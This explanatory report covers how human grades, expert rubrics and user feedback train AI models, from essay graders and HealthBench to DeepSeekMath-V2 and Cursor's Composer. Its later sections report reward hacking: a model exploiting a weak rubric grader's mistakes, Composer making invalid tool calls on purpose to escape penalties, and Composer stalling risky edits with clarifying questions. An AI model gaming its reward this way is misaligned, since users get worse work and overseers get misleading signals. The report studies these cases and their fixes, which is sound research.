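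Now suppose they agree on eight essays, but on each of the other two, one grader gives a 1 and the other a 3. With the same mix of scores, the weighted disagreement is 2 and QWK falls to 0.33, even though the graders agree more often.

Trained graders usually agree more than this, but they still disagree often. In *ICLE++* (2026), a collection of essays scored for overall quality and for separate traits, two annotators' agreement on overall quality was 0.755 on a related measure. Their scores for each trait differed by exactly half a point on 31–40% of essays.

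On the ASAP 2.0 essays, Ormerod and Kehat report a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, of 0.745 between human graders and 0.784 to 0.798 between the recorded scores and six models trained on human grades. The higher values don't show that the models grade better than people, because graders' random errors largely cancel out over thousands of training essays. A model can therefore match the recorded scores more closely than a second grader does without understanding the essays better.

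Disagreement between graders also limits how well any model can do on this test. If the graders' errors are random and independent, and QWK behaves like an ordinary correlation, a model that perfectly predicted the graders' consensus would score about √0.745 = 0.86 against a single grader, because it wouldn't reproduce that grader's errors. A model that scored well above 0.86 would probably have learned that grader's quirks or been trained on the test essays. The limit would be higher if the recorded scores combined several graders' judgements.

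More consistent grading would raise the ceiling, but it wouldn't remove biases that graders share, such as a preference for long essays. A model that copied such a bias would look accurate on this measure.

Kunievsky and Pertusi looked for a similar effect in PERSUADE, where richer students score 0.67 points higher than poorer ones. They attribute 69% of the gap to content, 26% to style and 5% to differences in how essays from the two groups are scored. A model trained on these scores would presumably learn to reward the same style. Some of that reward is legitimate, because clear writing is part of what the graders were asked to judge. The percentages are approximate, because a language model rewrote the essays in different styles and another model, not a person, predicted the scores of the rewrites.

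A grader's overall agreement can also hide weak results for some students. Ormerod and Kehat's models reached agreement of about 0.80 for grade 10, which supplied four-fifths of the test essays, but only 0.64 to 0.70 for grades 6 and 8. A school buying such a grader for 12-year-olds should ask for that age group's figures.

### Students who write for an automated grader

An automated grader is part of a data feedback loop when its developer trains the next version on essays that students wrote for it. Write & Improve's help pages describe such a loop. The first version learned from the Cambridge Learner Corpus, which contains 30 million words of exam essays with examiners' scores and corrected errors. Staff then annotate essays that users submit to the site and add them to the training data.

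According to Xu's *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Human*, the site returns a level and some feedback in under 15 seconds, and learners can revise and resubmit as often as they like. It marks an error only if it is more than 90% certain, because telling a learner that correct English is wrong does more harm than missing a mistake.

This caution is sensible for teaching, but it probably changes the data. Learners fix the errors the site's grader flags, so a larger share of the errors left in later drafts will be ones it missed. If the developer used the old grader's marks as labels, the new version would learn to miss those errors too. Human annotators can find them, so a small number of carefully corrected essays may be more useful than a large number marked only by the grader.

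The help page is undated, and the latest milestone it describes is the site's 2016 launch, so it is weak evidence that the loop still runs. The evidence is better that essays written for the site now train other systems. Users wrote the essays in the released corpus between 2020 and 2022, according to the accompanying paper, *The Write & Improve Corpus 2024*. Cambridge then released the final drafts, with corrections, for MultiGEC-2025, a research competition in correcting learners' grammar.

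Texas uses automated grading on a much larger scale, but it is less clear whether the graded work is fed back into training there. An engine scores every written answer on the state's STAAR tests, and people then score at least 25% of them, according to the Texas Education Agency. Officials estimated that using only people would cost an extra $15–20 million a year, the Longview News-Journal reported in *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*.

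The STAAR scoring engine learns to score each question from about 3,000 student answers that people have already scored, according to Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024). Those students weren't necessarily writing for an earlier version of the engine to score.

The state also sends human scorers the answers that the engine is least sure about. The engine performed poorly on these in 2024, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, which makes them especially useful for training. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that if the engine stops matching human scores, the agency pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers. This would complete the feedback loop if reprogramming means training on the new human scores, but the agency didn't specify that in its statement.

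### Chatbots and classroom software

How much schoolwork enters training through students' personal chatbot accounts is unknown, and most of it probably arrives without a grade. But a student might attach an essay and write, "My teacher gave this a C because the argument is unclear. Can you fix it?" This would give the developer a draft, a grade and a reason for the grade, which is more than most users' complaints contain. The developer couldn't be sure that the student wrote the draft without AI.

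Teachers' corrections could be more valuable still. If grading software suggests a 4 and the teacher changes it to a 3, the vendor gets a correct label for a case that its current model got wrong. Exam boards clearly train on examiners' marks. Cambridge, for example, used tens of thousands of marked scripts to build its automatic marker, according to Xu. The evidence that classroom software vendors train on teachers' marks is much weaker.

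RM Compare's *Training on Student Work* warns that some products blur the line between grading and training, and reserve broad rights to reuse anonymised work for "improvement". RM Compare sells assessment software and names no products, so its warning is a reason to read a vendor's contract but doesn't prove that vendors are training on teachers' corrections. The company says it does not train its own models on students' work by default. It would accept such training if schools chose it knowingly, for a stated purpose and a limited time, and got some of the benefit.

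### Student records and school contracts

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the main US law on student records, lets schools share records without consent with "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest. Since 2008, "school officials" has included outside contractors. Lindsay Weinberg of Purdue University argues in Inside Higher Ed that universities have so much freedom to define a legitimate interest that they could sell student information, though she gives no example of a university doing so under this exception. The Michigan students had volunteered for research, so their case instead raises the problem of how far an old consent form extends.

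Holmes, Wang and colleagues write in *The Cleaned Repository of Annotated Personally Identifiable Information* that, under FERPA, a school that deletes only a fixed list of identifiers from students' essays still needs consent to publish them. Only full anonymisation removes the need for consent, and it is expensive. The researchers had two people check each of 22,688 essays from an online course, and 31.2% contained personal details. An earlier automatic tool had found only 84% of the student names in essays, so the researchers replaced the personal details with realistic false ones to make any real name the checkers had missed hard to recognise.

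Contracts can protect student data more than the law requires. Anthropic and OpenAI already exclude data from their education plans from training by default, and the University of Michigan promises that what people enter into its AI tools will not be used to train the models. In September 2026, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a large US union, introduced a standard that school districts can add to their contracts. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) defines student data broadly enough to include grades, prompts and AI outputs tied to an identifiable student.

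Microsoft adopted the standard first, effective November 1, according to K-12 Dive. AFT (2026) announced Anthropic's agreement on November 9. The standard bans training on students' and educators' data, which should cover a teacher's corrections as well as a student's essay. Microsoft's agreement exempts some safety-related data (Education Week, 2026).

For companies that already excluded school accounts from training, the main change is that schools can enforce the promise. A company can rewrite its privacy policy, as Anthropic did for personal accounts in 2025, but a school with these terms can end the contract and seek damages if the company breaks them. Districts have to request the terms. Microsoft told Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, that about two dozen had expressed interest in its version by December 2, 2026. The terms cover only the companies'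 educational products, not personal accounts.

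## How do expert graders teach a model?

AI developers pay lawyers, doctors and bankers for judgements that can teach a model to do their work, whereas grades on school essays mostly teach a model to mark school essays. The experts write down what a good answer must contain, a second model checks thousands of answers against these criteria, and training makes the first model more likely to produce answers that meet more of them.

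### From rankings to written criteria

Josh Dzieza's 2026 feature for The Verge, which the Chinese news site ifeng translated as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes how this started. Developers had trained chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers and worried that progress was about to stall. The chatbots had become good at sounding clever but were too unreliable for much real work. Software was the exception because a program can automatically test whether code runs, so a model can try many solutions and learn from the ones that work.

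No such test exists for a legal memo. A memo can be well written, cite real cases and still fail to mention the deadline that decides the dispute, and a grader comparing two memos would have to know the law to notice. Even then, a grade of "A is better" leaves out the reason. A criterion such as "states that the claim expires after two years" includes it, and a grader with much less legal knowledge can check whether a memo meets it.

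A learned grader can agree much more closely with experts when it has written criteria. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, a model's scores correlated with experts' grades at 0.204 without a rubric and 0.627 with one. However, someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt that asked for quality scores, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

Rubrics also help where a program can check the final answer, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment in which using automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

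### One task, from prompt to review

Katya, a former journalist who asked Dzieza not to use her real name, did this work for Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies AI developers with experts and training data. On her first project, she and several hundred other people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote the ideal answer, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

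Many projects also require a question that the current model gets wrong, which workers call a "stumper". If a model answers a question perfectly every time, all its attempts get the same score, so there is no better attempt for training to reinforce. One retail expert told Dzieza that she was trying to stump models by asking for an inventory dashboard. She might find, for example, that the model counts returned goods as sold. She would then build a correct dashboard and add the criterion "subtracts returns from sales". A reviewer could check that the criterion makes sense on its own and that her dashboard meets it.

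Some contractors also write out the reasoning behind the ideal answer, in the style of a model's chain of thought. Others work in teams to create fictional companies, each with email accounts, calendars and a hundred or more documents. One was a mining business deciding whether to move into data centres. Another team then looks for tasks that a model fails inside each simulated company.

Working conditions can affect the data. Managers cut the time for the retail expert's tasks from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and she started asking chatbots for help, which the data companies forbid. Another contractor turned off his time-tracking software while reading instructions to look faster. A manager who relied on those records would underestimate how long careful work takes and set the next limit too low.

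### Pay, numbers and spending

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to a New York Times article by Lora Kelley that The Star reprinted in August 2026 as *The work of helping AI destroy work*. That is more than double the figure for November 2025, which was over $1.5 million a day according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. At the 2026 rate, Mercor would pay its contractors about $1.5 billion a year.

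This is about $930 a week for each contractor, or just under 19 hours of work at $50 an hour. That hourly rate was the median advertised on December 5, 2026, according to *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* by AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board that collects adverts from dozens of platforms. Most of Mercor's contractors therefore probably work part-time. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) similarly describes tens of thousands of experts on part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

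Specialists can earn much more. In October 2026, recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to Bloomberg figures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Pay also varies by platform. Surge AI advertised $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, while Volga Partners advertised $24, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

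Advertised rates overstate what people earn over a year, because projects stop without warning. One screenwriter waited five weeks for a project that managers kept promising was about to start. Rates also fall as projects go on. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, except that she also had to stump the model, in the same time and for $8 an hour less.

There is no good public total for the industry. Dzieza reports that developers have paid billions of dollars for professionals' criteria. Scale AI, one of Mercor's competitors, claims more than 700,000 graduates. That figure probably includes everyone who has signed up, whereas Mercor's 30,000 are people working in a typical week. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, wants to increase its workforce "by many orders of magnitude".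 He presumably did not mean this literally, since five orders of magnitude would be 3 billion people.

### From a rubric to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from medicine. A man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. A standard formula puts the total shortfall at 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

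Suppose a model writes two answers. The full-dose answer uses the formula and all the patient's test results, then recommends 780 mEq with no warning. The cautious answer uses the formula, recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the test results. The criteria below are shortened from the paper, but their points are unchanged.

| Criterion | Points | Full-dose answer | Cautious answer |
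|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the working, then the adjusted dose | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Explains that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pitfall: gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | 0 | 1 |
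| **Total out of 23** | | **8** | **18** |

An answer that avoids the pitfall earns its one point, which is how Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues handle negative criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The reward is then

reward = (points for good criteria met + points for pitfalls avoided) / total points.

The full-dose answer scores 8/23 = 0.35 and the cautious answer scores 18/23 = 0.78. Both papers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. If these were the only two answers, their average score would be 0.57. Training would make the cautious answer more likely because it is 0.22 above the average, and the full-dose answer less likely because it is 0.22 below. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 answers per question.

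A small mistake by the grader can reverse a ranking. The full-dose answer shows its working but gives no adjusted dose, so a strict grader gives it 0 of the 3 points for that criterion. A lenient grader might give it all 3, for a total of 11. A short answer that recommended 150 mEq and explained the danger, but showed no arithmetic, would get 10. Training with the lenient grader would favour the dangerous full-dose answer over the safe short one.

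### HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) showed that experts could write such criteria in large numbers. It contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. A model checks each answer against the physicians' criteria.

Leading models had doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). They were unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask the user for more information. Graders who rank two complete answers can easily miss this, since both answers might omit the question a doctor would ask first.

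HealthBench uses rubrics to test models, and Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI investigated whether rubrics could also train them. They had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, guided by reference answers. GPT-4o-mini then used the rubrics to grade answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, during its training. In relative terms, the best rubric method beat training on a simple score from 1 to 10 by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

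In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, which let them compare rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by a model.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
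| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', but only when the model had a reference answer to work from. Instead of writing every criterion, an expert could therefore write one good answer and let a model turn it into a checklist. Imitating expert answers gave the worst result, so those answers seem more useful as a source of criteria than as text to copy.

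The exact number of points each criterion is worth may not matter much. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. An expert with a spare hour should probably use it to add a missing criterion rather than debate whether an existing one deserves 3 points or 4.

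The 31% gain is somewhat suspect because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards during training and graded the main HealthBench results. Mahmoud and colleagues later compared GPT-4o-mini with three stronger models and found that it wrongly gave credit in 10% of its judgements on medical criteria and 20% on science criteria. A model that learned to exploit these mistakes in training would benefit from them again on the test. The gain on the multiple-choice test, which mostly avoids this problem, was only 7%.

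### DeepSeekMath-V2

In these experiments, people did their work before training started. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a full loop in which mathematicians grade a model's proofs, a learned grader takes over from them, and the graded model's new proofs help train the next grader. This loop is the clearest published example of how a developer can extend human grading.

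Proofs need this kind of grading because many have no final number to check, and a proof can reach a correct conclusion through an invalid step. The researchers collected 17,503 problems from contests on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had a DeepSeek model write the proofs. Its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors, so the researchers had it revise them several times.

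Mathematicians then scored a random sample of proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. Shao and colleagues do not say how many proofs the mathematicians scored, so nobody outside DeepSeek can calculate how much human work the loop needed.

**The grader.** The researchers trained a model to list the faults in a proof and then score it. Provided that the model used the right format, its reward was

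reward = 1 − |model's score − mathematician's score|.

If the mathematician scored a proof 0 and the model scored it 0.5, the reward was 0.5. But the model could give a bad proof the correct score of 0, justify it with an invented fault and still earn the full reward.

Mathematicians also scored the grader's criticisms, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers trained a checker on those scores and multiplied the grader's reward by the checker's score, so that a correct grade with an invented fault would get no reward. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate. However, the researchers measured this improvement with the same checker, so some of the rise could come from criticisms that it overrates.

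**The proof writer.** Next, the researchers trained a model to write proofs that the grader would score highly. They noticed that it often declared its own proofs correct even when the grader could easily find faults. They therefore made it assess each proof it wrote, and used the reward

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The self-assessment score depends on whether the model's score for its own proof matches the grader's and whether the checker accepts the model's reasons. A fatally flawed proof earns 0 if the model rates it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the model describes the flaw accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model does better by reporting a mistake than by hiding it, and better still by fixing it.

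**Automatic labels.** As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and mathematicians needed more time to find them. The researchers first gave the mathematicians several of the grader's analyses to review. They then automated this step too:

1. The grader analyses a new proof many times.
2. The checker examines every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority of its verdicts decides whether the fault is real.
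3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to a mathematician.

For example, suppose a proof gets a perfect score in six of eight analyses and a 0 in the other two, both for the same error. A simple majority vote would pass it. Under these rules, it gets 0 if two analyses are enough and the checker confirms the error. That is the right score because a single fatal error makes a proof invalid.

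In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figure.

The final model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of the six problems, and at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it scored 73.8%. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the top human score was 90. The model used a lot of computation to get these results, starting with 64 proofs of each problem, analysing each proof 64 times, and improving the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

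Mathematicians graded the final contest proofs, so these results do not depend on the learned grader being right. DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but this is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own grader scored the comparison. Shao and colleagues did not report a version trained without the mathematicians' scores, so their paper does not show how much the human grading added.

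### Why a little human grading goes a long way

Judging work is usually easier than producing it, and checking a specific criticism is easier still. A mathematician might need an hour to find the error in a long proof, but only a minute to confirm a grader's report that step 7 divides by a number that could be zero. Checking is also easier for a model, which is why Shao and colleagues could train the checker with less data than the grader needed.

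Repetition also helps. If a grader has a chance *p* of noticing an error each time it reads a proof, its chance of noticing it at least once in *n* readings is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reading has a 20% chance of finding the error, at least one of 16 readings will find it 97% of the time. The checker can then remove most of the false alarms that the extra readings produce.

Human work also becomes cheaper because a developer can reuse it. Gunjal and colleagues' method produces 16 answers to each of 20,000 questions, or 320,000 answers in a single pass through the data. At the prices Lambert gives, human grades for these answers would cost at least $320,000, and model grades under $3,200.

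### Errors that the grader and the model share

The repetition formula works only if the grader misses errors at random. If a grader has not learned that a theorem has an exception, its chance of catching a proof that ignores the exception is 0, even over 1,000 readings. The automatic process would then give the bad proof a 1, and the next grader would be trained to treat it as correct.

DeepSeek's design makes this more likely because the proof writer starts each round as a copy of the grader, so the two models probably share many gaps in knowledge. The mathematicians' final grading is reassuring for contest problems, where the writer usually recognised the faults in proofs it couldn't complete, but less so for research mathematics, where the relevant exception may not be widely known.

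Mahmoud and colleagues measured how quickly a model can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the model had just started to earn credit for. They counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

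With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising, but the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that showed the working but not the adjusted dose. In 35%, it assumed something the answer never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted something related but different. A better grader therefore reduces the problem but does not fix it. Experts could help by splitting "shows the working, then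 the adjusted dose" into two criteria.

Developers can also stop training before the damage becomes serious. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's requirements. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time that scores from the three stronger judges stopped improving, even though the training reward was still rising. The method needs no outside judges, so it takes few resources to run.

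Accurate grading is not enough if the rubric leaves something out. Even with the stronger grader, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The bicarbonate rubric shows how this could happen. It lists six things to include and only one pitfall, so a long answer with a false statement about another drug could still get full marks.

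### When experts disagree

A learned grader can only be as clear as the judgements it copies. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters scored students' answers to tasks on evaluating online information. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable on 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and on 5 of 31 in economics, so people may apply the same written criterion differently.

Graders' disagreements are often about quality rather than facts. In *FrontierFinance*, graders' scores had a correlation of 0.986, and the graders rarely disagreed about numbers. They disagreed about whether a financial model would be easy to check and maintain. In *FinTrace* (2026), which tests how AI systems use financial tools, people's agreement on the quality of final answers was only 0.567. A model's agreement with their consensus was 0.720, but as with the essay graders, this does not mean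 it judges better than people.

More specific criteria can reduce disagreement. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), lawyers agreed closely when the rubric broke a case down into the issues the court decided. Model graders were more lenient and sometimes confused similar legal concepts, a mistake Mahmoud and colleagues also found in medicine and science.

Many professional questions have no equivalent of a court's decision to settle the right answer. One good lawyer might advise a client to settle while another would go to trial. Training on either lawyer's rubric would teach the model that the other is wrong, and averaging their scores would reward an answer that neither would give. A developer could drop every criterion on which experts disagree, but then the model would get no training on the decisions where clients most need an expert.

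## How much do these loops speed up capability gains?

Developers pay expert graders by the hour, but users' reactions cost them almost nothing and increase with each new customer. Whether this feedback speeds up capability gains depends on how much a model improves with more of it, and on how many extra users the improvement attracts. Researchers have rarely measured either effect, and most of those they found were small.

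### The case that usage compounds

Companies often call this kind of loop a data flywheel. For example, when a coding tool gets better, more programmers use it. Their reactions reveal mistakes that the developer's own tests missed, and fixing those makes the tool better again. A rival can buy the same chips and hire the same experts, but it needs its own users to get reactions to its model.

The amount of data can be very large. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day. (Cursor is now called Grok Build, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.) If only 1% of those requests produced a suggestion that a programmer accepted or rejected, that would be 4 million judgements a day, which would cost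 at least $4 million at the price Lambert gives for paid human comparisons.

Real use also includes things that simulations leave out. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments, and a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase how many long tasks a model finishes. Suppose an agent, a model that works through a task by itself, has to get 100 steps right and fails 1% of the time at each step. If one failure ruins the task, the agent finishes 37% of its tasks. Halving the error rate would raise that to 61%.

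The largest public example is Grok 4.5, which Cursor and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI trained together and released in July 2026. Cursor says the training data included trillions of tokens of its data on how people and agents work with code. The companies' chart showed the model beating Claude Opus 4.8 on several key benchmarks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is consistent with user data speeding up capability gains, but the model also had SpaceXAI's computing power, so the result does not show how much the user data contributed.

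### The case that returns fade

The first thousand complaints about a model will mostly concern its commonest mistakes, and the next thousand will mostly repeat them. A simple way to describe this is a power law, in which error falls slowly as the amount of data *N* grows:

error = c × N^−0.1

The exponent and the figures below are invented, with *c* chosen so that a million rated conversations give an error rate of 20%.

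| Rated conversations | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 20.0% |
| 2 million | 18.7% |
| 10 million | 15.9% |
| 100 million | 12.6% |
| 1,024 million | 10.0% |

Doubling the data cuts the error by about 7% (2^−0.1 ≈ 0.93). Halving the error takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as much data, so a company that doubled its data every year would need ten years.

With an exponent of −0.5, four times the data would halve the error. A company with a steep curve could therefore gain more from a few thousand users than one with a flat curve would from millions. The curve also describes a fixed set of tasks. When a model gains a new ability, such as operating a web browser, its developer has almost no feedback on it, so the first users' complaints may be very useful.

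### How strong would the loop have to be?

Let *g* be the strength of the loop, meaning the further improvement that one unit of improvement brings about by attracting users and their data. A first gain of 1 leads to a further gain of *g*, which leads to another of *g*², and so on. If *g* is below 1, the total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g).

For example, suppose a developer finds a training method that cuts errors by 1%, and *g* is 0.2. The better model attracts users whose data cuts errors by another 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. The loop increases the original gain by a quarter, then fades out until something else improves the model.

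The total gain grows quickly as *g* approaches 1. It is twice the first gain when *g* is 0.5, 10 times when *g* is 0.9, and 100 times when *g* is 0.99. If *g* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the model would keep improving until the company ran out of new users or their data stopped helping.

Diminishing returns make a high *g* hard to reach. With the invented exponent of −0.1, 1% more data cuts errors by about 0.1%. Each 1% cut in errors would therefore have to bring in 2% more data for *g* to be 0.2, and 10% more for *g* to be 1. A small coding tool that is winning customers from larger rivals might manage 10% for a while, but a chatbot that most potential customers already use could not.

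### Cursor Tab

Cursor has published unusually specific results from its feedback loops. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

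0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

At a 40% chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns 0.15 on average. At 10%, it loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Training therefore pushes Tab to make a suggestion only when there is at least a 25% chance that the programmer will accept it.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and they would still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Fewer unwanted suggestions make it easier to concentrate, but this is mostly an improvement in when Tab makes suggestions, and it provides little evidence about whether Tab can write better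 code.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor trains it on live use:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns their reactions into reward signals.
2. It calculates how to change the model's weights and makes the update.
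3. It runs the new version on tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version, and the next cycle begins.

This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In A/B tests, which gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. If the 2.28% is a relative change and users had previously kept, for example, 70% of edits, they would now keep 71.6%.

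Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles produced these gains. If users already kept more than half of the edits, the gains can't have come from every cycle, because a 2.28% increase every five hours would double that share within a week, to more than 100%. The speed of a loop is therefore a poor guide to how fast the model improves.

The A/B test is still better evidence than a comparison of two product releases, since the groups of users should otherwise be similar. Its main weakness is that the measures resemble the reward. Cursor trains Composer partly on what happens to the model's edits and then reports that more of them stay in the code. Programmers probably find the new version more useful, but the figures don't show that it can solve problems the old one couldn't.

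Most companies get far less feedback than Cursor. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that NVIDIA provides to over 30,000 employees. The researchers collected 495 negative examples in three months, or about one for every 60 employees. In 26 of these (5.25%), the system sent a question to the wrong place, and in 16 (3.2%), it reworded a question badly.

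The researchers fixed the routing problem by training a much smaller model, which was 96% accurate and cut the delay by 70%. Better training on rewording raised accuracy on that task by 3.7%. The researchers needed only a few dozen complaints to identify what to work on, but the main benefit was a cheaper and faster assistant.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor releases new versions so often because its training method needs on-policy data. The method estimates which change to the model would raise the average reward:

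gradient of average reward = average of [ reward × gradient of log π(output | situation) ]

Here π is the probability the model gives an output, and its gradient is the direction to adjust the weights to make that output more likely. The average has to include outputs in the proportions the current model produces them. Those proportions change after one update, so the old log no longer matches them.

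Suppose Composer adds an unwanted comment to half of its edits, users delete these comments, and training reduces the rate to one edit in twenty. If Cursor trained again on the old log, the data would still reflect the earlier rate, so training would keep discouraging comments and might remove ones that users want. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that stale data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

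Fresh data is still noisy. A user may delete a correct edit because the plan has changed, or keep a faulty one without reading it. Cursor needs very large batches to average out this noise, which limits how much a company with few users could gain by copying the method.

### Two reward hacks

Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. In one case, Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

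The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some of those questions were probably useful, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

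Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. The argument holds for a broken tool call that leaves the task unfinished. It is less convincing when the model asks a polite question, because the user may answer without realising that the model could have started work. To catch that problem, Cursor had to monitor the rate of edits as well as users' reactions.

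### What live feedback can't do

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, calls the live loop "pretty inefficient" at present, partly because expensive chips sit idle while Cursor waits for reactions. He says it also can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one long enough to provide feedback.

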